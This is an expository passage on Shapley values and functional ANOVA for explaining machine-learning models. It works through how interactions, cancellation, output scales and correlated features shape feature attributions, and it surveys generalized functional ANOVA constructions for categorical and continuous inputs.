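The formula explains the zero in the example of Hiabu and colleagues. For the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, -0.7)$, with a correlation of 0.3 and marginal removal, the main effects were 0.4 and −1.3 and the interaction was −0.8. Therefore

$$\phi_1 = 0.4 - 0.4 = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = -1.3 - 0.4 = -1.7.$$

The two values add up to −1.7, the difference between the prediction of −1.1 and the constant of 0.6. But $x_1$ affects the prediction at this input. With $x_2$ at −0.7, the function equals $-0.7 - 0.4x_1$, so raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the prediction by 0.4.

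The zero is the average of $x_1$'s contributions over the two orders of arrival. If $x_1$ arrives first, the expected prediction rises from 0.6 to 1, a change of +0.4. If it arrives second, the prediction falls from −0.7 to −1.1, a change of −0.4. Hiabu and colleagues call this value misleading, and it is if one takes it to mean that $x_1$ has no influence. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never adds anything gets a value of zero, but a feature can also get zero because its contributions cancel, as they do here.

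The zero value for $x_1$ also depends on how we remove features. It is 0.3 if we average each feature separately, and 0.6 if we use the baseline of −1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

Cancellation can also distort rankings of features over a whole dataset. SHAP importance is the average of $|\phi_i|$ over many inputs. It takes the absolute value after adding up the main effect and the interaction shares, so positive and negative parts have already cancelled. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each share first, or reporting an importance for each component. They compare the approaches on the function

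$$x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4.$$

SHAP importance ranks $x_1$ and $x_3$ equally, above $x_2$ and $x_4$. Component importance shows that $x_1$ acts only alone, $x_2$ and $x_4$ only through interactions, and $x_3$ in both ways. The paper that proposes the component measure notes that it lacks the theoretical motivation of the usual additive importance measures.

Even without any cancellation, two different models can have the same Shapley values, as the two three-player games did. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent with mean zero, and compare $x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1x_2$ at the input $(2, 2)$. Both functions equal 4 there, and both average to zero. The sum has two main effects of 2, while the product has no main effects and an interaction of 4, which is split equally between the features. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 2 in both models. But if $x_1$ dropped to 0, the sum would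 fall to 2 and the product to 0. Someone advising a rejected applicant therefore cannot work out from a Shapley value of 2 how much the score would change if the applicant changed that feature.

Any formula that gives one number per feature has this limitation, because a model with ten features can have up to 1,023 components besides the constant, and the formula has only ten numbers to represent them.

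### Scatter in dependence plots

A SHAP dependence plot has one dot for each row of the data. Its horizontal position is the value of a feature, and its vertical position is the feature's Shapley value. The dots often form a cloud around a curve, so people with the same age, for example, can have quite different Shapley values for age. Writing out the formula shows why:

$$\phi_i(x) = f_i(x_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

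The main effect $f_i$ is the same for all data points with the same $x_i$. The interaction shares also depend on the other features, so dots with the same $x_i$ can have different heights.

In the example of Hiabu and colleagues, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $x_1 + x_1x_2 - 0.3$. At $x_1 = 1$, a dot lies at $0.7 + x_2$, which is 0 for someone with $x_2 = -0.7$ and 1.7 for someone with $x_2 = 1$. At $x_1 = 0$, every dot lies at −0.3, so there is no scatter, but the interaction still contributes 0.3 to every dot and the main effect contributes −0.6. The scatter measures how much the interaction shares vary between people, not how large they are.

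It is tempting to draw a smooth line through the cloud and call it the main effect. This works if the features are independent, because the interaction shares then average to zero at each value of the feature. With correlated features it can fail. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example are jointly normal, the average of $x_2$ among people with a given $x_1$ is $0.3x_1$, so the centre of the cloud lies at

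$$x_1 + 0.3x_1^2 - 0.3.$$

This is a curve, although the main effect, $x_1 - 0.6$, is a straight line. The partial dependence plot has the right shape in both cases.

Much of what a dependence plot shows can be interaction. In the bike-share model, the working-day feature has no visible main effect, yet its Shapley values differ from row to row. They must consist almost entirely of shares of interactions, mainly with the hour. Bordt and von Luxburg plot the Shapley values of age for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the most similar people in the data to predict whether a Californian earns more than 50,000 dollars. The dots scatter around a curve, but the scatter disappears when they plot the component of age instead.

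### Counting an interaction in part, in full or not at all

Equal division is one choice among several. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort explanation methods by how much of an interaction they credit to each feature involved. A pure effect leaves interactions out, a full effect includes all of every interaction, and a partial effect includes a share. For single features, their partial effect is the Shapley value. They illustrate this with three independent features of mean zero and the function

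$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3,$$

in which each term is also a component. The weights for the effect of $x_1$ are:

| Effect of $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial (Shapley) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Full | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the input $(1,1,1)$, every component equals 1 and the prediction is 5. The pure effects are 1, 1 and 1, which add up to only 3 because they leave out both interactions. The full effects are 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 8 because they count the two-way interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times. The Shapley values are about 1.83, 1.83 and 1.33, which add up to 5.

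Efficiency is a reason to prefer the Shapley value, but the pure and full effects measure simpler quantities. The pure effect is the change from adding a feature when nothing else is known, and the full effect is the change that occlusion measures. Each is a difference between two predictions, while the Shapley value averages many such differences. Someone who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails needs the full effect, whether or not the features' full effects sum to the total change in the prediction. The full effect takes two evaluations of $v$, whereas an exact Shapley value can take as many as $2^d$.

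The three effects can have different signs. In the example with the zero, the pure effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and the full effect is −0.4. With two features, the Shapley value is always halfway between the pure and full effects.

Fumagalli and colleagues find a similar reversal in a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. The model scores the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at about 0.81, compared with 0.54 at the baseline. The word "but" has a negative pure effect, while its partial and full effects are positive. It interacts positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable", which they explain by suggesting that "bad, but" signals a change of mind. That seems plausible for this sentence. Few people would care about the pure effect here, which is the model's reaction to "but" with every other word missing.

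A gap between a feature's pure and full effects is a sign that it takes part in interactions. In a model of Californian house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues measure how much each feature contributes to the variance of the predictions. Median income has almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mostly through interactions that involve latitude and longitude. Equal pure and full effects at a single input do not rule out interactions, because several interactions can cancel.

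### When Shapley values recover the model's curves

All of these difficulties come from interactions, so one would hope that they disappear in a model that has none. Under marginal removal they do. Suppose that

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^d g_j(x_j),$$

where the curves $g_j$ can have any shape. When only the features in $S$ are known, each known feature contributes the height of its curve, and each missing feature contributes the average height of its curve:

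$$v(S) = c + \sum_{j \in S} g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)].$$

Adding feature $i$ replaces the average of its curve by the curve's actual height. The change is the same whatever else is known, so there is nothing to average over the orders of arrival, and

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)].$$

Shapley values recover an additive model when each feature's Shapley value equals the model's own curve for that feature, shifted so that it averages zero over the data. In the lender's model without a pair term, the loan curve already averages zero, so an applicant who asks for 25,000 dollars gets a Shapley value of 0.4 for the loan, which is the height of the curve at that amount.

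The result holds even when features are correlated. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each average involves only one feature, so it doesn't matter how the features vary together. Marginal removal may create unrealistic combinations of features, but this doesn't affect the result because an additive model treats each feature separately.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove a more general version, and their argument shows why averaging cannot create an interaction. If a term $g_T$ of the model does not use some feature $i$ in a set $S$, the average of $g_T$ is the same whether or not $i$ is known. In the inclusion-exclusion formula for $f_S$, every subset of $S$ without $i$ has a partner that differs only by including $i$ and has the opposite sign, so the contributions of $g_T$ cancel in pairs. If the model has no interactions, every term uses at most one feature, so every set of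 two or more features contains one that the term doesn't use, and all interaction components are zero. The same argument applies to models with interactions up to a given order, for explanations that also assign values to groups of features.

Lundberg and Lee had already shown a special case in 2017. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, the Shapley value is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. The newer result requires neither linearity nor independence. Baseline removal also recovers the curves, shifted to be zero at the reference value instead of on average. Conditional removal recovers them if the features are independent, but generally not if they are correlated.

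There is also a useful converse. Suppose that every feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature, so that none of the dependence plots has any scatter. By efficiency,

$$f(x) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i(x_i),$$

which is an additive model without interactions. A full set of plots without scatter is therefore evidence that the model is additive, at least for inputs like those in the plots.

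Recovery also shows that, in an additive model, a Shapley value compares a feature's contribution to a prediction with its average contribution, whereas a gradient describes how the model behaves near the input. This difference is easy to miss because Shapley values explain individual predictions. If a scorecard's income curve is a step function, for example, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so judging by the gradient, income would seem to have no effect. The Shapley value of income is the height of the applicant's step minus the average height, which can be large.

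The theorem is about exact Shapley values, but most software approximates them, so Bordt and von Luxburg tested whether Kernel SHAP also recovers an additive model. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for many sets of known features. They trained a GAM without interactions to predict whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes, using Folktables Travel, a dataset of 133,549 Californians from 2016 with ten features each. They then ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings. For the feature POWPUMA, a code for the area where a person works, the estimated values lie almost exactly on the model's curve.

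This is encouraging, but the test is easy. They compare one feature by eye, and an additive model is the best case for Kernel SHAP. Without interactions, $v(S)$ is the constant plus a fixed amount for each known feature, which is exactly the form the regression fits. We can learn little from this result about the accuracy of Kernel SHAP on models with strong interactions.

### Log-odds or probability

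Bordt and von Luxburg explained the GAM's decision function, which is its score in log-odds. If they had explained the predicted probability instead, the Shapley values would generally not have matched the GAM's curves. A logistic model that is additive in log-odds has interactions in probability, because probability is a nonlinear function of log-odds.

Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds. The table shows the probability with neither, one or both, for three starting points. The interaction is the probability with both, minus twice the probability with one, plus the probability with neither.

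| Starting log-odds | Neither | One | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

The interaction is zero in every row when measured in log-odds, but in probability its sign changes with the starting point. In the first row, the second feature adds little because the probability is already close to 1. In the last row, the first feature adds little because the probability is still close to 0. Both nonzero values come from converting log-odds to probability, so the −0.28 doesn't show that the two features carry overlapping information, nor does the +0.28 show that they reinforce each other.

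Shapley values divide these interactions equally between the features. With a baseline at the first starting point, each feature gets 2 in log-odds. In probability, a feature gets 0.38 if it is present alone, but each gets $0.38 - 0.14 = 0.24$ if both are present. A dependence plot in probability would therefore show scatter even though the model is additive in log-odds. When effects are small, the difference hardly matters. For the lender's applicant, with curve heights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a starting point of −1.4, the interaction in probability is about one percentage point.

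*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises the issue for logit and probit models, which analysts often use for yes-or-no decisions. A lender can make identical decisions using log-odds or probability, since every cut-off in log-odds has an equivalent cut-off in probability, but the explanations of those decisions still differ.

The difference between explaining probabilities and explaining log-odds is largest when the model is confident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example in which two redundant cues support a prediction. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Shapley values computed on probabilities make both cues look unimportant, so the paper explains log-odds instead, which is a standard option in the SHAP software.

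Changing the scale does not make every model additive, though. In the same paper's test on e-SNLI, a dataset for judging how one sentence relates to another, an additive fit explains a median of only 33 percent of the variation in log-odds and 3 percent in probability. The two figures refer to different targets, so they don't show which scale is better.

The order of the calculations also matters. The recovery proof averages log-odds. A program that averages probabilities and then converts the result to log-odds can create an interaction. Suppose one feature adds 2 to a log-odds of 0, and the other adds or subtracts 2 with equal chance. When the second feature is missing, adding the first raises the average probability from 0.50 to 0.74, which increases the log-odds by only 1.05. When the second feature is known, adding the first increases the log-odds by exactly 2. This problem doesn't arise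 with a single baseline, because there is nothing to average.

Models of survival times have the same difficulty, with more scales to choose from. They predict the hazard, the momentary risk of an event such as death, and from it the probability of surviving to a given time. The Cox model, a standard choice in medicine, is additive in the logarithm of the hazard. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* that a Cox model with independent features and no interactions on the log-hazard scale has interactions in both the hazard and the survival probability. They also simulate such a model with three features and find these interactions when they decompose its true functions.

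For example, if two risk factors each double the hazard, the relative hazard is 1 with neither factor, 2 with one and 4 with both, so the interaction is $4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. The interaction in survival also changes over time, even though each factor's effect on the log-hazard stays constant. It is about −0.06 when the survival probability without either factor is 90 percent, and about +0.12 when that probability has fallen to 37 percent.

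Langbein and colleagues recognise that hazard and survival are the clinically relevant quantities, but conclude that only the log-hazard reflects the true structure of interactions without artifacts of this kind. That conclusion holds for the models they study, in which risk factors multiply the hazard. But if each of two factors added a fixed amount to the hazard, raising it from 1 to 2 to 3, taking the logarithm would create an interaction. Whether a model has interactions therefore depends on both the model and its output scale.

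I expect the intended use will usually determine the choice of scale. To check what a logistic model has learned, log-odds are the natural choice because the model adds its terms on that scale. But a lender's expected loss depends on the probability of default, and a patient cares about the probability of surviving. If a treatment halves the risk of death, it saves more lives among patients at high risk than among those at low risk. This is an interaction on the probability scale, and a doctor deciding whom to treat first should know about it.

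## What correlated features do to the components

Under marginal removal, the Shapley values of a model without interactions recover the model's own curves, however strongly the features are correlated. Under conditional removal they generally don't, and we can see why with the model $f(x) = x_1$, which has two features but doesn't use the second. Suppose both features follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.6. For example, a lender might score applicants by income alone, where $x_1$ is income, $x_2$ is years of schooling, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average.

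### A model that uses one feature

With nothing known, the expected score is 0. Once we know $x_1$, the score is $x_1$, whether or not we also know $x_2$. If we know only $x_2$, conditional removal averages the income of people with that much schooling, which is $0.6x_2$. The inclusion-exclusion formula then gives

$$f_1 = x_1, \qquad f_2 = 0.6x_2, \qquad f_{12} = x_1 - x_1 - 0.6x_2 + 0 = -0.6x_2.$$

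So schooling has a main effect in a model that never uses it, and it also takes part in an interaction that the function lacks. The two terms cancel in the total, which is still $x_1$, but they don't cancel in the Shapley values:

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.3x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.6x_2 - 0.3x_2 = 0.3x_2.$$

At the input $(1,1)$ these are 0.7 for income and 0.3 for schooling. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives the same result. If schooling arrives first, the expected score rises from 0 to 0.6, and income adds the remaining 0.4. If income arrives first, it adds 1 and schooling adds nothing.

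Marginal removal differs only in $v(\{2\})$. When only $x_2$ is known, it averages income over everybody, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. The only component left is $f_1 = x_1$, and the Shapley values at $(1,1)$ are 1 and 0.

The recovery proof breaks at the step where a term of the model has the same average whether or not we know a feature that the term doesn't use. Here the term is $x_1$ and the feature it doesn't use is $x_2$. Learning $x_2$ moves the average of $x_1$ from 0 to $0.6x_2$, so $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(\{2\})$ no longer cancel in the formula for $f_{12}$. The same happens in any additive model $c + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, for which conditional removal gives

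$$v(S) = c + \sum_{j \in S} g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_j(X_j) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The last sum can change every time another feature becomes known.

This also changes how to read a dependence plot. For people with $x_1 = 1$, the Shapley value of income is $1 - 0.3x_2$, which varies with their schooling, so scatter in the plot under conditional removal is not evidence that the model has an interaction. The trend through the points also has a slope of 0.82 instead of 1, because people with one more unit of income have 0.6 more units of schooling on average, and each unit of schooling lowers the Shapley value of income by 0.3.

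### Baseline, marginal and conditional components compared

Fumagalli and colleagues work out the components of linear functions under all three ways of removing a feature. For $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$, baseline and marginal removal return the two terms, each shifted by a constant, and no interaction. With standardised normal features of correlation $\rho$, conditional removal gives

$$f_1 = (\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)\,x_1, \qquad f_2 = (\beta_2 + \rho\beta_1)\,x_2, \qquad f_{12} = -\rho\,(\beta_2x_1 + \beta_1x_2).$$

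The slope $\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2$ equals the slope from regressing the score on $x_1$ alone. It includes the part of $x_2$'s effect that can be predicted from $x_1$, so it can have the opposite sign to $\beta_1$. With $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = -2$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the main effect of $x_1$ has a slope of −0.2, although the model's output rises with $x_1$ when $x_2$ is held fixed.

If the model contains a product, the correlation affects marginal removal as well. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and a correlation of 0.6, their formulas give:

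| Removal | Constant | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $x_1x_2$ |
| Marginal | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | $x_1x_2 + 0.6$ |
| Conditional | 0.6 | $0.6x_1^2 - 0.6$ | $0.6x_2^2 - 0.6$ | $x_1x_2 - 0.6x_1^2 - 0.6x_2^2 + 0.6$ |

Correlation only shifts the components up or down under marginal removal, but it changes their shape under conditional removal. When $x_1$ is very high or very low, $x_2$ tends to have the same sign, so the expected product is large in both cases and the main effect becomes a parabola.

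When do the decompositions agree? Fumagalli and colleagues prove three cases:

- If the features are independent, conditional and marginal removal agree for every model, because known features carry no information about missing ones.
- If the model is linear, marginal removal agrees with baseline removal at the feature means, even when the features are correlated.
- If the features are independent and the model is linear in each feature while the others stay fixed, as $x_1x_2$ is, all three agree, again with the baseline at the means.

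A curved effect is enough to make baseline and marginal removal give different results. For a term $x_2^2$ at $x_2 = 1$, a baseline of 0 gives a main effect of 1, while marginal removal gives 0 because the average of $X_2^2$ is also 1. Neither rule produces an interaction, so the results differ only because the rules subtract different reference values.

They also ran a synthetic test with four normal features, in which every pair had the same correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. One target function was $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3$, so the fourth feature did nothing. They fitted a linear model with the right terms to 10,000 samples, which reproduced the function almost perfectly, and explained its output at $(1,1,1,1)$. Baseline and marginal removal gave each used feature an effect of 2 and the unused one 0, at every correlation. For conditional removal they used the true conditional distributions, and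 the exact values for this function are:

| Correlation | Pure effect, used | Pure effect, unused | Shapley, used | Shapley, unused | Full effect, used | Full effect, unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1.68 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 1.53 | 1.41 | 0.07 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, any one feature nearly determines the others, so even the feature the model doesn't use gets a pure effect of 5.4 out of a total of 6. A used feature has a full effect of only 0.07, because the other three already provide almost all of its information. The Shapley value therefore divides the prediction nearly equally among all four features, although the model uses only three.

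In a second function, Fumagalli and colleagues added the interactions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$. The effects under marginal removal then depend on the correlation too. The pure effect of $x_3$ becomes $2 + \rho$, because $x_3$ multiplies $x_1x_2$, whose average is $\rho$. This shift is modest compared with the one under conditional removal, and the unused feature's effect is still zero.

### Unrealistic inputs or unused features

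Marginal removal's weakness is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. When the correlation is 0.6, it produces inputs near $(2,-2)$ about 320 times as often as they occur in the data. The model has had little or no training data there, so its output may be close to arbitrary.

That is harmless for an additive model but matters a lot for other models. Hiabu and colleagues point out that two models can agree on every input that occurs in the data and still have different Shapley values under marginal removal. They cite experiments by Slack and colleagues (2020) showing that someone can exploit this to hide how important a protected feature is to a model.

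*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) makes a related objection to baseline and marginal removal, arguing that both overemphasise the algebraic structure of the model at the expense of the statistical structure of the data. The paper uses conditional removal throughout. This method depends only on what the model does where there are data, so changing the model elsewhere can't affect the explanation. The drawback is that it also produces the 0.3 that schooling received above.

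One might hope for a method without either fault, but an extreme case rules it out. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and are 1 or −1 with equal chance. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ then agree on all data. At the input $(1,1)$, the removal methods give:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

A method that evaluates models only at inputs in the data has to give both models the same pair of values. If it also gives zero to every feature a model ignores, then $x_2$ gets zero because the first model ignores it, and $x_1$ gets zero because the second model ignores it. But efficiency requires the values to add up to 1. When one feature duplicates another, a method therefore cannot satisfy efficiency, give zero to unused features and disregard unrealistic inputs all at once.

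Hiabu and colleagues conclude that with correlated features, a local explanation is meaningful only if it lists all interactions. This is too strong in general, since marginal removal explains $f(x) = x_1$ correctly without listing any. For models with interactions, it's a fair warning about interpreting a single number per feature.

Which fault is worse depends on the purpose of the explanation. If an applicant asks whether the lender's model uses schooling, marginal removal gives the right answer, zero. A regulator might instead ask whether people with less schooling get lower scores, and conditional removal correctly shows that they do. But the regulator can't tell from the 0.3 alone whether the model uses schooling directly or only income. Conditional components are a poor guide to interactions in the model itself, because they contain interactions that come entirely from the data.

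### Synergy and redundancy

In the income example, schooling and income each partly predict the score on their own, but most of the information they provide overlaps. The $-0.6x_2$ term subtracts what the two main effects count twice.

Enouen and Liu separate this kind of interaction from the more familiar kind with two quantities, both based on conditional removal:

$$V_S = \operatorname{Var}\bigl[f_S(X_S)\bigr], \qquad C_S = \operatorname{Cov}\bigl[f(X), f_S(X_S)\bigr].$$

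The features in $S$ interact if $V_S$ is positive. The interaction is a synergy if $C_S$ is also positive, and a redundancy if $C_S$ is negative. If the features are independent, the components are orthogonal and $C_S$ equals $V_S$, so every interaction is a synergy. In the income example, the interaction has a variance of $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and a covariance with the score of $-0.6 \times 0.6 = -0.36$, so it is a redundancy. The components' covariances with the score add up to the score's variance. Here income contributes 1, schooling 0.36 and the interaction −0.36, for a total of 1.

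Shapley values can't distinguish the two kinds. Suppose another lender's model is $0.5x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.4x_1x_2$, where the features are independent with mean zero and reinforce each other. At $(1,1)$ its score is also 1. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so the Shapley values are $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$ and $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$, the same as in the income example, where the features repeat each other.

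The definition works less well when both things happen at once. Take the product $x_1x_2$ again, with standard normal features of correlation $\rho$. Its interaction under conditional removal is $x_1x_2 - \rho x_1^2 - \rho x_2^2 + \rho$, and the covariance with the product is

$$C_{12} = (1 + \rho^2) - \rho \cdot 2\rho - \rho \cdot 2\rho = 1 - 3\rho^2.$$

At a correlation of 0.5 this is 0.25, a synergy. At 0.6 it is −0.08, a redundancy, even though the function is still the same product, a clear case of two features working together. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that the covariance mixes synergistic and redundant effects. Its sign depends on which effect is larger, so an interaction classed as redundant may still include real synergy.

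They also prove that when features are correlated, the functions without conditional interactions are a strict subset of the additive models. The income example is additive but not in this subset. With two correlated normal features, the only linear functions in the subset are constants, because $-\rho(\beta_2x_1 + \beta_1x_2)$ is zero everywhere only if both weights are zero.

### Generalized functional ANOVA

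Statisticians have another way to handle dependent features, which doesn't start from removing anything. It imposes a condition on the components directly: each component must be orthogonal to every function of fewer of its own features. Written out, for every set $T$ strictly inside $S$ and every function $g$ of the features in $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_S(X_S)\, g(X_T)\bigr] = 0.$$

Any part of a pair component that can be predicted from one of its two features must move to a main effect. According to Ferrere and colleagues, this idea already appears in Stone's 1994 work. Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem in 2007 and called it generalized functional ANOVA, and Chastaing and colleagues studied in 2012 when the decomposition exists and is unique. The condition is weaker than in classical functional ANOVA, where any two different components are orthogonal, because it allows the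 main effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be correlated.

For $f(x) = x_1$, the conditional components violate the orthogonality condition. The interaction term $-0.6x_2$ must be orthogonal to every function of $x_2$, but its average product with $x_2$ is −0.6. The decomposition with $f_1 = x_1$ and all other components zero satisfies the condition, because a main effect only has to be orthogonal to constants, meaning it averages to zero, and zero components are orthogonal to everything.

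No other decomposition of $x_1$ satisfies the condition. Suppose $x_1 = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + g_{12}(x_1,x_2)$ satisfies it, where $g_1$ includes any constant. Then $g_{12} = x_1 - g_1 - g_2$ is a sum of functions of single features. But the condition makes $g_{12}$ orthogonal to all such functions, and therefore to itself, so $g_{12}$ is zero. This leaves $x_1 - g_1(x_1) = g_2(x_2)$. With a correlation of 0.6, a function of $x_1$ can equal a function of $x_2$ only if both are constant. Main effects average to zero, so $g_2$ is zero and $g_1$ is $x_1$.

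The conditional main effects are like the slopes from separate regressions, each with one feature. With two features, the generalized main effects come from fitting both curves together, so $x_2$ is credited only with what $x_1$ can't already explain. For the product $x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.6, this shrinks the main effects from $0.6(x_i^2 - 1)$ to about $0.44(x_i^2 - 1)$. The interaction is now orthogonal to both main effects, so its covariance with the product equals its variance, about 0.30. An interaction between the only two features of a model can therefore never come out as redundant, and the overlap appears as a correlation between the main effects instead.

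Dividing each of these components equally among its features, as before, gives the Shapley values of the game $v(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} f_L(x_L)$. These values equal the ordinary SHAP values when the features are independent. In the income example they are 1 and 0 at $(1,1)$. In general, if the decomposition is unique, a feature that the model ignores gets zero, because the decomposition without that feature meets every condition. But $v(S)$ is no longer the expected prediction given the features in $S$. In the example $v(\{2\})$ is 0, although someone who knows an applicant's schooling would expect a score of $0.6x_2$.

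### A closed form for categorical features

For a long time the drawback was practical. With dependent features, as Herren and colleagues note, one loses the simple formula of the classical version. Two papers from 2026 supply explicit constructions. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, treat features with finitely many categories. For a set $S$ and a choice $z$ of one category per feature, leaving out each feature's last category, they define

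$$\psi_S^{z}(x) = \frac{\prod_{i \in S}\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{x_i = z_i\} - \mathbf{1}\{x_i = \text{last}\}\bigr)}{p_S(x_S)},$$

where $p_S(x_S)$ is the probability of the values $x_S$ and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The numerator is a sign or zero. Dividing by the probability is the trick that makes the functions orthogonal in the required way, because taking an average multiplies by the same probability again and only the signs remain.

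For example, suppose a model has two yes/no features, low income ($x_1 = 1$) and a large loan ($x_2 = 1$). Each applies to half of the applicants, and their correlation is 0.6. The model is again the AND function.

| $x_1, x_2$ | Probability | $\psi_{12}$ | AND | Interaction in AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | −10 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | −10 | 0 | −0.4 |
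| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

Among applicants with $x_1 = 0$, the probability-weighted values of the pair function $\psi_{12}$ sum to $0.4 \times 2.5 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0$, and the same holds in every other row and column of the two-by-two grid. $\psi_{12}$ is therefore orthogonal to any function of one feature. We can find how much of $\psi_{12}$ AND contains by adding each function's values at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and subtracting the other two. Constants and main effects cancel in this sum, which is 1 for AND and 25 for $\psi_{12}$, so the interaction is $\psi_{12}/25$, as in the last column. The rest of AND is a constant of 0.4 and, for each feature, a main effect of 0.25 if the trait is present and −0.25 if it is absent.

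For an applicant with both traits, each feature has a Shapley value of $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3$. Conditional removal also gives 0.3, but from main effects of 0.4 and an interaction of −0.2. The Shapley values agree even though the interactions have opposite signs.

The theorem behind this holds for any number of categorical features and any dependence between them. Every function is a weighted sum of the $\psi_S^z$, and grouping the terms by $S$ gives components that satisfy the orthogonality condition. The weights solve a system of linear equations, with one equation for each possible combination of categories. The weights always exist, but they are unique only if every combination has a positive probability.

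Real data almost never meet that requirement. In the paper's simplest example, two yes/no features are always equal, so one can write the model with either. As in the earlier duplicate problem, someone has to choose which one to use. In another example, the two features are never both 1. Any function on the three remaining combinations can be written as a constant plus two main effects, so one can't tell from the data whether an interaction exists.

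The paper's procedure resolves the ambiguity by going through the functions in order of the size of their feature sets, smallest first, and keeping each one that adds something new. It sensibly prefers main effects to interactions, but between duplicate features it keeps whichever column comes first. In a test on the function $\operatorname{sign}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3)$ with $x_3$ always equal to $x_2$, the selected functions leave out $x_3$ entirely. That is a valid description of the data, but swapping the two columns would move the credit to $x_3$.

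Their results on real data vary with the problem. A dataset of mushrooms has 22 features and about $10^{14}$ possible combinations, of which 8,124 occur. Main effects alone almost exactly reproduced a tree model that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms. Main effects explained 45 percent of the variance of a model for the game Connect-4, 36 percent for the video game Dota 2, and 0.3 percent for a model that classifies poker hands, where a single card means very little. If the budget runs out before the components add up to the prediction, the method divides the remainder equally among all features. This restores efficiency, but it also gives credit to features that may have contributed nothing.

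As a check, they compared their Shapley values with those from Kernel SHAP on two datasets that contain every combination of feature values equally often. The features are then independent, so the two methods should agree, and for most features and classes they nearly do. But the largest mean squared difference was 0.044, which means a typical gap of about 0.2 for that feature. Kernel SHAP used only 200 background samples, which may explain some of the gap.

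### Continuous features

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues extend the construction to continuous features. They assume that the features lie in a box, with each scaled to run from −1 to 1, and that their joint density stays between two positive bounds throughout the box. They credit Hooker with showing that the decomposition exists and is unique in this setting, and they add a description of the spaces the components belong to.

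Legendre polynomials take over the role of the signs. These are a standard family of polynomials $P_1, P_2, \dots$ whose integrals from −1 to 1 are all zero. For each set $S$ and each choice of degrees $m_j \ge 1$, the new functions are, up to a constant factor,

$$\xi_S(x) = \frac{\prod_{j \in S} P_{m_j}(x_j)}{p_S(x_S)},$$

with $p_S$ now the joint density of the features in $S$. To check the orthogonality condition, multiply $\xi_S$ by any function of a smaller set $T$ and take the average. The density cancels. At least one feature of $S$ is missing from $T$, so its polynomial is the only factor that depends on it, and it integrates to zero.

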